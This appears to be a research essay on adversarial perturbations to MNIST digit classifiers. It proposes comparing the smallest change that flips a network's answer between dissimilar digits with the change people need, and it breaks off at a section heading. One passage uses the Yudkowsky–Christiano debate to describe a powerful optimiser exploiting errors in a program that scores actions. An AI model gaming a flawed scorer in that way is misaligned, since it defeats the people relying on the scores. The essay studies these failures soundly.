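# Adversarial perturbations between dissimilar digits as a test of human-like representation

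## Digit classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, found by optimisation, that makes the classifier assign a different class. These perturbations drew attention in the early 2010s because they turned out to be surprisingly small. A network that classifies nearly every ordinary digit correctly may classify a 7 as a 1 after small changes to its grey levels, even though people can still easily read it as a 7. The size of the change required, and what the altered digit looks like to a person, can serve as a test of whether the network relies on the same features of a digit as people do.

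### The images and the network

Most of this work uses MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits from the mid-1990s. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the images to their writers, who were US Census Bureau employees and high school students. The students' digits are harder to read. The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then placed its centre of gravity at the middle of a 28 by 28 pixel frame. They put 60,000 images in a training set and 10,000 in a test set.

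Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Most of the values are close to 0 or 1, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe the images as essentially binary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The list doesn't mark which pixels belong to the same stroke, so any classifier that uses strokes has to recover them from the numbers.

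A neural network turns the 784 numbers into ten scores, one per class, through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, built a typical small network for a teaching demonstration. Two convolutional layers apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, a layer of 128 units combines the results, and a final layer produces the ten scores. The softmax function then converts the scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the largest number. The values in the middle layers make up the network's representation of the image.

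During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher on the training images. A standard network is one trained only in this way. Standard networks classify ordinary digits well. Hummel and colleagues' network got 98.63% of the test images right after two passes through the training set, and a version of LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s, got over 99% when Yadav and Bottou retrained it.

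### Measuring a change

A perturbation r of an image x is a second vector, or list, of 784 numbers. Adding the two pixel by pixel gives the altered image, x + r. A positive entry in r adds ink, a negative entry removes it, and a zero leaves the pixel unchanged. Every pixel of x + r must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

A norm measures the size of r by turning its 784 entries into a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that change. It isn't a true norm in the mathematical sense, but the field calls it one. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

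Suppose three pixels change by 0.5 each. Then L0 is 3, L-infinity is 0.5, and L2 is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = √0.75, or about 0.87. Here is that change next to two others:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, 0.5 each | 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels, 0.031 each | 784 | 0.87 | 0.031 |
| One pixel, from blank to full ink | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three grey specks in the top row and the faint tint over the whole image in the row below have the same L2 size but look very different. The specks are sixteen times larger than the tint under L-infinity, while the tint is about 260 times larger than the specks under L0. Calling a change "small" therefore means little without naming the norm. Carlini and Wagner decline to choose a best norm, and say that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

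Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer. A decision boundary is the set of images where the two top scores tie and the answer switches from one to another. The boundary between two classes is flat in a classifier with no hidden layers, but hidden layers let it bend. For a particular image of a 1, the smallest r that makes the answer 6 is the shortest path from that point to the region of 6s. This is the minimal perturbation for source class 1 (where the image starts) and target class 6 (where the change is meant to take it). The path may cross other regions, so the distance to 6 can be much longer than the distance to the nearest wrong answer.

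### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by L2 norm, that makes a network assign x + r to a chosen target class. Computing r exactly is hard in general, so they approximated it with an optimiser that uses the network's gradients (the rates at which its loss, a measure of error, changes with each pixel).

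Szegedy et al. (2013) found a very close adversarial example, their term for an altered image, for every image they tried on every network they studied. For two small MNIST networks with two hidden layers each, the average change that reduced accuracy to 0% had an L2 size of about 1.6 for one and 1.8 for the other. (They reported root-mean-square changes per pixel of 0.058 and 0.065. Multiplying these by 28, the square root of 784, the number of pixels in an image, gives L2.) For comparison, filling three blank pixels with ink changes an image by 1.7 in L2.

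Szegedy and colleagues compared optimised changes with random noise and found that the errors depended on the particular pattern of the change, not just its size. They tested three networks that misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Random noise with a root-mean-square size of 0.06 raised the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while optimised changes of about the same size raised it to 100% on the network they were optimised against. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from blank to ink, left 51% of the answers correct on digits that a person can hardly read.

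Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had independently found something similar in work first presented in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. The altered image looked only slightly like a 7. When they added a term to the search that favoured images close to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, though the classifier's score changed more slowly. The appearance of an altered digit therefore depends partly on the search method, which matters for any test that relies on appearance.

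Convolutional networks, for which Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results, have the same weakness. When Hummel and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 0.15, their network's accuracy fell from 98.63% to 32.47%. With changes of up to 0.30 it fell to 0.41%, but with changes of up to 0.02 it was still 97.58%. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. Carlini and Wagner changed a photograph classifier's answers by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Digits require larger changes, which a person who looks closely will often notice, but Goodfellow and colleagues, who used changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, report that people still read such images without difficulty.

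Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that ten years of effort have made networks harder to fool, but that networks are still far behind human vision.

### Transfer between networks

An altered image often produces a wrong answer on a network that was not used to make it. This is usually called transfer. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks, A, B and C. A and B had different layer sizes and trained on the same half. C had the same layer sizes as A and trained on the other half. Changes optimised against A gave an error rate of 26.2% on B and 5.9% on C.

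Those numbers are modest, given that all three networks got about 2% wrong anyway. But a minimal perturbation moves the image only just past A's boundary, so many unsurprisingly fall short of the boundaries of B and C. When the authors enlarged the same changes from a root-mean-square size of 0.06 to 0.1, the errors rose to 98% on B and 43% on C, while random noise of size 0.1 still gave less than 3%. They concluded that the perturbations were not specific to one training run or one set of images. The figure for C supports this conclusion, though it also shows that changing the training data weakens the effect considerably.

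Later work has tried to identify when transfer happens. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and links transfer to shared architecture, pretraining and training data. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that transfer can be weak between two networks of the same architecture if only one of them is robust, and stronger between robust networks with different architectures.

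### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary away from the training images. At each step the trainer searches, within a fixed budget such as an L-infinity size of 0.25, for the change that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights on the altered image while keeping the original label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the whole procedure as one problem:

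$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss, which is averaged over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. No person checks whether x + δ still looks like the digit y. The procedure gives x + δ the label of the original image x, which is safe only as long as the allowed changes are too small to turn one digit into another.

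Goodfellow and colleagues made this fast enough to be practical by replacing the full search with a single step along the gradient. Their network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, which left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Mądry and colleagues used many small steps, found that this required larger networks than ordinary classification does, and kept accuracy on MNIST above 89% against the strongest attacks in their tests. However, they trained against L-infinity changes, and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the network remains highly susceptible to L2 and L0 perturbations.

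### Why digits

A test that compares a classifier with people needs images that people agree on, and handwritten digits are among the best available. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag the 100 most suspicious labels among the 10,000 MNIST test images, then showed each flagged image to five people. Fifteen labels failed the check, or 0.15% of the test set, against 5.83% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag, so the true numbers could be somewhat higher. An older estimate puts human error on MNIST at about 0.2%, but *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007), which repeats it, warns that it doesn't rest on the whole test set.

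In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people judged images from MNIST and from a synthetic set, answering yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. Agreement on the MNIST images was 0.973 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the majority disagreed with the official label about 3% of the time. The researchers were particularly interested in ambiguous digits, so the 3% shouldn't be read as a rate for MNIST as a whole. A generative model had made the synthetic images by blending two digits, and the majority disagreed with the model-generated label on about a third of them. We therefore can't assume that people will agree about altered digits as well as they do about ordinary ones.

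The other reasons are practical. Each image has only 784 pixels, so searching for the smallest change takes little enough computation to repeat over thousands of images. A digit is also made of only a few strokes, so anyone can see whether the change has closed a loop, cut a line or just scattered grey over the background. It is much harder to specify the equivalent changes between a photograph of a dog and one of a cat.

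*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes MNIST as typically a bad choice for studying defences against adversarial perturbations, and notes that robustness researchers have moved on to larger sets of photographs. The paper still uses MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone considered the problem even remotely close to solved.

### The test

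The test starts with an image that both people and the classifier call a 1, and a target class that people rarely confuse with 1 and that shares few strokes with it, such as 6. The experimenter finds the smallest change, under a stated norm, that makes the classifier answer 6, records its size, and then asks people what digit the altered image shows. A program can do everything except this last step. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an optimiser can only find inputs that raise the loss, and a person has to judge whether they still look normal. If the change is tiny and people still see a 1, the classifier does not see the digit as they do. If the change has to redraw the digit until people also see a 6, the classifier may see it as they do.

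## From the smallest change to a claim about perception

The digit test measures the size of a change and collects people's answers, but its conclusion is about how a network sees. Five steps connect the two:

1. People tell digits apart by their visible shape, so turning a clear 1 into something they call a 6 takes a change that they can see.
2. If a network tells digits apart by the same features, it switches from 1 to 6 at roughly the same images where people switch.
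3. The smallest change that makes such a network answer 6 is then about as large as the smallest change that makes people answer 6.
4. A search finds a much smaller change that makes this particular network answer 6, and people still call the altered image a 1.
5. So this network doesn't tell 1s from 6s by the same features as people, at least near this image.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The reverse argument is that the network sees digits as people do, since the search finds only large changes that redraw the digit. This argument needs the further premise that a network using other features would be unlikely to require such a large change.

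The claim about people in step 1 is empirical. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Lukas Schott and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knew in 2018, people differ from standard networks in not having a decision boundary close to almost every image.

Counting errors on ordinary images can't replace the search for the smallest change. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, by Zack M. Davis, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows why. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million more random points. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were shorter than 1 or longer than 1.3. The network therefore misclassified some points on the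 spheres, and random sampling had missed them all.

### Two distances and their ratio

For an image x and a target class t, the two distances in the argument are:

$$d_M(x,t)=\min_r\{\|r\| : M(x+r)=t\}$$

$$d_H(x,t)=\min_r\{\|r\| : H(x+r)=t\}$$

M(x + r) is the network's answer to the altered image and H(x + r) is people's answer. People don't always agree, so H needs a rule, such as the most common answer from a panel of viewers. The first distance is the size of the minimal perturbation and the second is the human minimum, both measured in the same norm.

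Their ratio, d_M/d_H, measures the network's distance relative to the human distance. An L2 distance of 1.5 means little alone, but if people need a change of 5, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 0 means that the network classifies the image as a 6 after a much smaller change than people need. A ratio near 1 means that the network and people switch after changes of about the same size. A ratio above 1 means that people see a 6 in images that the network still puts in some other class.

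Any ratio other than 1 guarantees that people and the network disagree about some image. If d_M is smaller than d_H, the network's minimal perturbation makes the network answer 6 but is too small to make people do so. If d_M is larger than d_H, the smallest change that makes people answer 6 is too small to make the network do so. If the network still answers 1 in this second case, the image is an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that people give it a new label while the model keeps the old one. A ratio of exactly 1 guarantees neither agreement nor disagreement, because two changes of the same size can alter different pixels.

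Both distances are hard to measure because finding a change that works gives only an upper bound on the smallest one. Davis notes that any image can turn into any other by gradual blending. If x′ is a real 6, and people start to answer 6 when the blend is a fraction a of the way from x to x′, then d_H is at most a‖x′ − x‖, but it could be much lower. Davis also describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo in which L2 changes of up to 30 to photographs altered the category that people reported. Two photographs from the same collection typically differ by about 130, so even a halfway blend would take a change of about 65.

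An inflated d_H makes the ratio too small, and an inflated d_M makes it too large. But the refutation in steps 4 and 5 doesn't depend on an exact d_H. If the network answers 6 and people answer 1 for the same image, they disagree, however large the human minimum is.

### Size and appearance

An experimenter can judge a result by the size of the change or by what the altered image looks like. These can come apart. Take an invented case in which filling 16 blank pixels beside a 1 sketches just enough of a loop for people to answer 6, and no smaller change does so. The human minimum under L2 is then √16 = 4. Two networks, here named after what it takes to move them, give these results:

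| Network | Smallest change that gives a 6 | L2 | Ratio | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 400 blank pixels, 0.2 each | 4 | 1 | A 1 behind a grey haze |
| Loop | 4 pixels of the loop, full ink each | 2 | 0.5 | A 1 with the start of a loop |

The haze network has a perfect ratio, but a grey haze is no part of a 6. The loop network has a worse ratio, but it responds, though too readily, to the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 1. Most people would probably say that the loop network is closer to human vision, yet a ranking by size alone would put the haze network first. This can happen because two changes of the same size can produce very different images. If the haze covers none of the 16 loop pixels, the hazy image and the image that people call a 6 are √(16 + 16), or about 5.7, apart, while each is only 4 from the original 1.

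Schott and colleagues consider a minimal adversarial example meaningful when it starts to look like something people could assign to either class. A minimal perturbation stops just past the network's boundary, so if people's boundary is in the same place, they should disagree about the altered image. If it looked like a clean 6, people would already have switched to 6 at a smaller perturbation, and the ratio would be above 1. The hazy 1 fails this criterion despite its ratio. The 1 with the start of a loop also fails, but it comes closer to meeting the criterion.

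They also require at least 99% accuracy before calling MNIST solved. Without a condition like this, a useless classifier could do very well on perturbation size. For example, one that answers 1 to every image will never answer 6, so its d_M is infinite.

Davis reaches a similar idea by thinking about the attacker. He writes that attacking a robust classifier amounts to looking for the smallest change that alters what the image "really" looks like to people. This describes what success would be, not how any existing network behaves. If a network met this description, d_M would estimate d_H, and an experimenter could use the network to find small changes that affect people. Gaziv and colleagues did roughly this with photographs.

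*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) warns that people are very good at finding meaningful features that link random objects, and cites an experiment in which people found themes in random lists of words. A viewer who knows that the target is 6 may well find a 6 in the haze, so it is safer to ask which digit the image shows than whether it looks like a 6.

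The argument can also become circular. Some definitions of an adversarial example require the altered image to look unchanged to people. An experimenter who keeps only such images can't present people's disagreement with the network as a discovery. The digit test avoids this problem as long as the search minimises only the size of the change and people judge whatever images it produces.

### What a small change refutes

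One altered image is enough to show that a network doesn't match human perception exactly. If the network classifies it as a 6 and people confidently call it a 1, the two divide up nearby images differently. Using dissimilar digits such as 1 and 6 makes the disagreement harder to dismiss, because it can't be attributed to an ambiguous original.

The network receives exact pixel values, so it can detect changes in grey level that are too slight for a person to see. This finer resolution would explain why the network detects the change, but not why the change counts as evidence for a 6. People don't use whatever pattern produced that answer.

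The pattern may still predict the label well. Davis summarises work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute many adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in the data but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. A network that relies on them has learned something true about its training images, and ordinary training doesn't favour the features that people notice. A tiny d_M is therefore evidence against the network representing digits as people do, but it doesn't show that the network has learned nonsense.

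The refutation also holds only near the image tested. A network might switch much too early near one thin, slanted 1 and at about the right place near another, and an average over many images would hide this. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone* (2019) raises a similar problem with an experiment that compared people's labels for adversarial images with a machine's. The main results were the percentage of people who agreed with the machine and the percentage of images on which the majority did. But agreement varied widely between images, even though the machine had misclassified all of them with high confidence. The reanalysis takes this variation as evidence of particular qualities in some of the images, not of a general similarity between people and machines. This is a reason to report the ratio separately for each image and each pair of digits.

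### What a large change leaves open

A classifier can match human perception only if its minimal perturbations are large. Schott and colleagues consider every commonly used norm a poor measure of perceived difference, but they argue that a classifier that is robust in terms of perceived difference should also be robust under these norms. If a small change to the pixels doesn't affect how a digit looks to people, a network that sees as they do will ignore it.

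A large minimal perturbation isn't sufficient evidence of human-like perception. The simplest counterexample is a standard network preceded by a step that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The rounding step needs no learning. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to one of those values, so for most of them a change of less than 0.5 disappears before the image reaches the network. The minimal perturbation under L-infinity becomes far larger, but the network still uses the same features. Schott and colleagues found that such rounding could achieve much of the L-infinity robustness that Mądry and colleagues had obtained by adversarial training.

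A weak search can also make d_M look large. Mądry and colleagues used an L2 search to find altered digits that seemed to make sense to people. Schott and colleagues attacked the same defence with a method that doesn't use gradients and found L2 changes less than a third of the size, which were also much less meaningful. The earlier search had therefore overestimated the distance to the network's boundary.

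How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often networks that use other features also pass. Suppose that 10 networks out of 100 see digits as people do, and all 10 pass. If 9 of the other 90 also pass, a network that passes has a 10 in 19 chance (53%) of being human-like. If training has pushed every network towards passing, so that 45 of the other 90 pass, the chance falls to 10 in 55 (18%). In both cases, a network that fails has no chance of being human-like, because we assumed that all the human-like networks pass.

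These numbers are invented, but they show why passing the test is weaker evidence when a network has trained on something close to it, as in adversarial training. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Davis between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist argues more generally that something optimised to look good to people can behave differently where nobody has optimised it to do so.

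### Can training remove the errors?

Davis and the people he argues with care about digits because they worry about a similar failure in programs that score possible actions. Such a program may score nearly all ordinary actions correctly, but a powerful optimiser searching for the highest-scoring action may find one that the program scores highly by mistake, just as an attacker finds a 1 that the network classifies as a 6. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, the dialogue's sequel, agrees that fooled image classifiers are worrying, because they indicate that "the machines aren't really seeing the same images we are".

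*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes an exchange from 2018 on whether training can remove such errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called this one of his two critical points of disagreement with Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. By this he meant special inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but break the labelling that people intended. He didn't expect a competitive training method without them to exist by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, and he thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would iron them out. (He was cheering on Ian Goodfellow's work on the problem all the same, and would have recommended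 giving him $1 billion if he could use it productively.)

Christiano thought the problem was probably insufficient scale. His best guess was that classifying every perturbation of natural images correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

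The digit test is more relevant to Christiano's claim than to Yudkowsky's, because Christiano was talking about perturbations of natural images, which d_M measures. Yudkowsky was talking about any squiggle that a powerful intelligence could find, and some of these may be far from every natural image. A network could have a ratio of 1 for every digit in the test set and still classify some unrelated pattern as a 6.

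In 2024, Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view. He pointed to the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Its accuracy held up until the L2 budget reached about 4, and by then the search was deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. To Davis, the network appeared to be seeing the same digits as people. He found the photograph experiment even more striking, because changes optimised against adversarially trained networks also changed what people reported, while random changes of the same size did not. He concluded that non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry can mostly explain adversarial examples, and that better methods may be able to remove them. He said that his own eyes were inexpert and that it might still be too early to decide.

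The digits are the weaker part of Davis's case, since Schott and colleagues had already found much smaller changes that fool that defence. Davis mentions in a footnote that such networks remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and that some of the altered digits still contain meaningless specks. The photographs are better evidence because people looked at the altered images. But Salvatore and colleagues report that networks were still far behind human vision in 2026, so Christiano's prediction hasn't come true yet.

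A commenter under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* offered to bet money that, if two networks were trained on the same images, some changes would fool one of them while the other network and people kept their original answers. For small digit networks, the transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that the commenter would win, since most changes that fooled one network failed on a second one trained on the same images. But nearly all of those changes fooled the second network too once they were enlarged, so the two networks seem to have been sensitive to much the same patterns and to have differed mainly in how strong a pattern had to be to change their answers. This fits Davis's explanation better than the bet alone would suggest.

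Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, objected in a comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms". He argued that it may teach a network to give less weight to certain features without fixing whatever made the network rely on them. He thought the underlying faults were that networks put too much emphasis on fine pixel-level detail and give confident answers even when that detail suggests one class and the overall shape suggests another. A person who saw a 1 covered in 6-like texture would at least hesitate.

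Another commenter replied that the emphasis on fine detail fades as networks grow, citing an image classifier with 22 billion parameters. When shape and texture conflicted, it went by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Dai suspected that the designers had deliberately corrected for the fault while scaling up, so size alone might not explain the improvement. The commenter conceded that adversarial examples for such a network "definitely still exist" and would just look less weird. If so, a network's adversarial examples can look less weird while its minimal perturbations stay small, as with the loop network in the invented case.

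Dai's other objection is about the labels, which adversarial training carries over from each original image to its altered versions. This is safe only while the training budget stays below d_H for every image and every target class. Beyond that limit, successful training will push the ratio above 1. People can check where the limit lies for digits, but Dai doubted that anyone could do so for the situations a very capable AI might bring about. Asking people to label each one would be slow and expensive, and he thought that adversarial examples might fool people too.

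## Choosing which digits to compare

The smallest change that makes a person see a different digit depends heavily on which two digits the experimenter picks. A 1 needs only one more stroke to become a 7, so even a network that sees digits as people do should switch after a fairly small change. A network that relies on a pattern people don't notice will also switch after a small change, so the two networks are hard to tell apart. Their results should differ much more for a 1 and a 6, because the human-like network needs a large change and the other one probably doesn't.

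### An illustration with calculator digits

L2 distances are easy to work out for seven-segment digits, the kind on a pocket calculator. These digits are much simpler than handwriting, so the numbers are only an illustration. Each digit uses some of the same seven bars, and an 8 uses all of them. If each bar covers 9 pixels, switching one bar on or off changes 9 pixels by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √9 = 3.

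A 1 consists of the two bars on the right, and adding the top bar makes it a 7. Turning a 1 into a 6 requires removing the upper right bar and adding the five missing ones. This changes 54 pixels, giving a Euclidean distance of √54, or about 7.35. No other pair of digits differs in as many as six bars.

Now take a network that switches after a change of size 2 in both cases, and treat the full redraw as the human minimum:

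| Change | Bars changed | Human minimum (L2) | Network's minimum (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 6 | 6 | 7.35 | 2 | 0.27 |

The same network produces ratios of 0.67 and 0.27. A ratio of 0.67 might be consistent with a slightly less stable version of human vision, but 0.27 is much harder to reconcile with human-like vision.

The full redraw probably overstates the human minimum, since people would name the new digit before every bar was fully dark. If they switch when the redraw is half done, the human minima fall to 1.5 and 3.67, and the ratios rise to 1.33 and 0.54. This reverses the result for 1 and 7, where the network now seems to switch too late, but for 1 and 6 it still seems to switch too early. A dissimilar pair therefore leaves more room for error in the human minimum, which nobody knows precisely.

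### Published pictures and the nearest class

Many published pictures of altered digits come from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. These attacks usually end in a class close to the starting image. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defines an attack's "forbidden distance" as the maximum distance it can move an image. The attack can turn a class only into neighbours within that distance.

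In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis relied on the best-known example, a figure showing digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Besides the 9 that becomes a 7 or a 4, Davis points out an 8 that becomes a 3 when it loses its middle left. Mądry and colleagues write in the caption that the changes are large enough to make people misclassify the digits too.

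The digits paired in these striking pictures already have similar shapes. On a calculator display, 9 and 4 differ in two bars, as do 8 and 3, while 9 and 7 differ in three. All three changes also mainly erase ink. A network could handle these changes as people do and still classify a 1 as a 6 after someone adds a few specks to it. The figure is therefore good evidence about where this network separates similar digits, but weak evidence about other pairs.

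Some pairs may never turn up in an untargeted attack. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues wanted to show people altered digits for every combination of true digit and wrong answer. Their untargeted attack never made the network answer 0 for a 1, and it never produced the pairs 1/6, 4/1, 5/1 or 7/6. They filled the gaps with images from a targeted attack but left the responses to those images out of their analysis. Studying 1 and 6 therefore requires a targeted search, which accepts only the chosen answer.

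A small demonstration from 2020 used a chosen target. It compared two MNIST networks of the same design, one standard and one made robust by adversarial training under an L2 limit, by altering images step by step to raise each network's score for 0. With the robust network, a 5 lost its distinguishing features and became a recognisable 0. The standard network produced at best a very rough 0 in much heavier noise. The robust network also did well with 6s and 8s but usually failed with 4s. The demonstration's author attributed this to 4 and 0 not being alike. The calculator digits fit this explanation, since 8 is one bar away from 0, 6 is two, 5 is three and 4 is four.

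Someone who saw only the 5s would think much better of this network than someone who saw only the 4s. The demonstration is weak evidence, because it gives no counts and relies on its author's impression of the pictures. It also kept raising the score instead of stopping at the smallest change. But there is reason to expect the same from other adversarially trained networks, because their training covers only changes small enough to leave the original label true, and a 4 must change much more than that to become a 0.

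### Ranking pairs by dissimilarity

An experimenter can rank pairs of digits by how often people confuse them, how similar people say they look, how many strokes must change to turn one into the other, or their pixel distance. These rankings overlap, but they differ on enough pairs that the choice of ranking matters.

Confusions are the most direct measure, because the human minimum also depends on when people change their answer, but people rarely confuse digits. In *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2007), four students each identified 2,003 correctly labelled handwritten digits from a US Postal Service collection. They made 190 errors in total, an error rate of 2.37%. There are 90 ordered pairs of digits (counting 1 to 6 and 6 to 1 separately), so the average is about two errors per pair. That is too few to tell whether a 1 is further from a 6 or from an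 8.

Difficult images can show which digits people confuse. In *Human Identification of Problematic Handwritten Digits for Pattern Recognition*, Khoury (2011) asked sixty people to name 54 MNIST digits that were difficult for classifiers, along with 20 typical ones, and recorded when they changed their minds. They did so mostly for images that could be a 0 or a 6, a 2 or a 7, a 3 or a 5, or a 4 or a 9. These pairs are good ones to avoid, but the results can't rank the pairs that people hardly ever confuse.

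Another remedy is to make the digits hard to see. Keren and Baggen (1981), in *Recognition models of alphanumeric characters*, showed eight students seven-segment digits for between 2 and 4.4 milliseconds, adjusting the time so that each student got about 70% right. On average, students confused two digits less often when the digits differed by more bars. Individual pairs often depart from this pattern, as this selection from their results shows. The L2 column again assumes 9 pixels per bar.

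| Pair | Bars that differ | L2 | First read as second | Second read as first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 3 | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| 4 and 9 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 5.20 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 and 7 | 4 | 6 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 and 7 | 5 | 6.71 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 7.35 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The digits 1 and 6 differ in more bars than any other pair. Yet the students confused them more often than 3 and 6, which differ in half as many bars. The third most common misreading of a 1 was 6, after 7 and 4. Each of the small percentages is based on a handful of responses, so the order at the bottom of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Still, 6 and 7 look at least as good a choice for the digit test as 1 and 6.

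Part of the disagreement arises because a count of bars treats them all alike. Keren and Baggen fitted a model that weights each bar by its importance in telling digits apart. The bottom bar got 2.08 and the middle bar 2.06, but the lower right bar got only 0.52. Every digit except 2 contains the lower right bar, so seeing it rules out only 2. Counting strokes in handwriting would have the same problem, and the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as one stroke.

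Calculator digits can also be a poor guide to handwritten ones. The students rarely confused 2 with 7, but Khoury's viewers sometimes wavered between them, presumably because a hastily written 2 can lose most of its base, which can't happen on a calculator. An experimenter who used the flashed digits to choose pairs for MNIST might treat 2 and 7 as dissimilar, and so test the network on a distinction that people sometimes find difficult.

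Similarity ratings are quicker to collect. Wong and Szücs (2013), in *Single-digit Arabic numbers do not automatically activate magnitude representations*, had 20 adults and 15 children rate every pair of printed digits from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale, which took each of them 15 minutes at most. They compared these ratings with two measures calculated from the digits' shapes. The first was the number of bars two digits share on a calculator display, divided by the number they don't share. For the second, they laid one printed digit over another and divided the number of overlapping pixels by the total number the two digits covered.

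The adults' ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the bar measure and 0.69 with the pixel measure. Squaring these correlations shows that the bar measure accounts for about 35% of the variation in the ratings and the pixel measure for about 47%. Either measure would therefore rank many pairs differently from how people do. The children's ratings agreed much more closely with the adults', with a correlation of 0.91, so the ratings don't seem arbitrary.

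Wong and Szücs also timed people as they decided whether two digits were the same. Of the measures they tried, only the ratings predicted these times, and they explained just 11% of the variation among adults and 7% among children. I think such small percentages are weak evidence on their own, but they favour asking people over counting bars or pixels.

 

Ratings are limited too, because they give each pair of digits a single number, while confusion data separate 1s mistaken for 6s from 6s mistaken for 1s. Otherwise, the two kinds of data should agree fairly well if Garrett, Bennett and colleagues are right in *Wheel of Fortune* that distances between people's mental representations of numerals explain why people confuse them.

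Pixel distance can be measured without human participants. For a particular 1, a program finds the distance to the closest real 6 in the collection. This works on handwriting, gives a separate answer for every image, and puts an upper bound on the human minimum. But a slight sideways shift can add more distance than a new stroke, so ranking pairs by pixel distance may have little to do with shape. The ranking would also favour any classifier that simply compares pixels, because such a classifier would need its largest changes on the pairs ranked as dissimilar. It is better to rank the pairs with human data on handwritten digits and keep pixel distance for the upper bound.

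### Adding strokes and erasing them

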